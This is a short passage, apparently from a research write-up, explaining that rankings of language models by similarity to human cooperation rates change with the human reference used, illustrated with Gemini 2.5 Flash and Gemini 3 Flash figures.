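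Rankings of models by similarity to people depend the most on which human reference is used. In Affonso's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. If people cooperate 37% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash is closer to them (about 9 percentage points away, compared with 20), but if they cooperate 45.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash is closer (about 12 points away, compared with 17).
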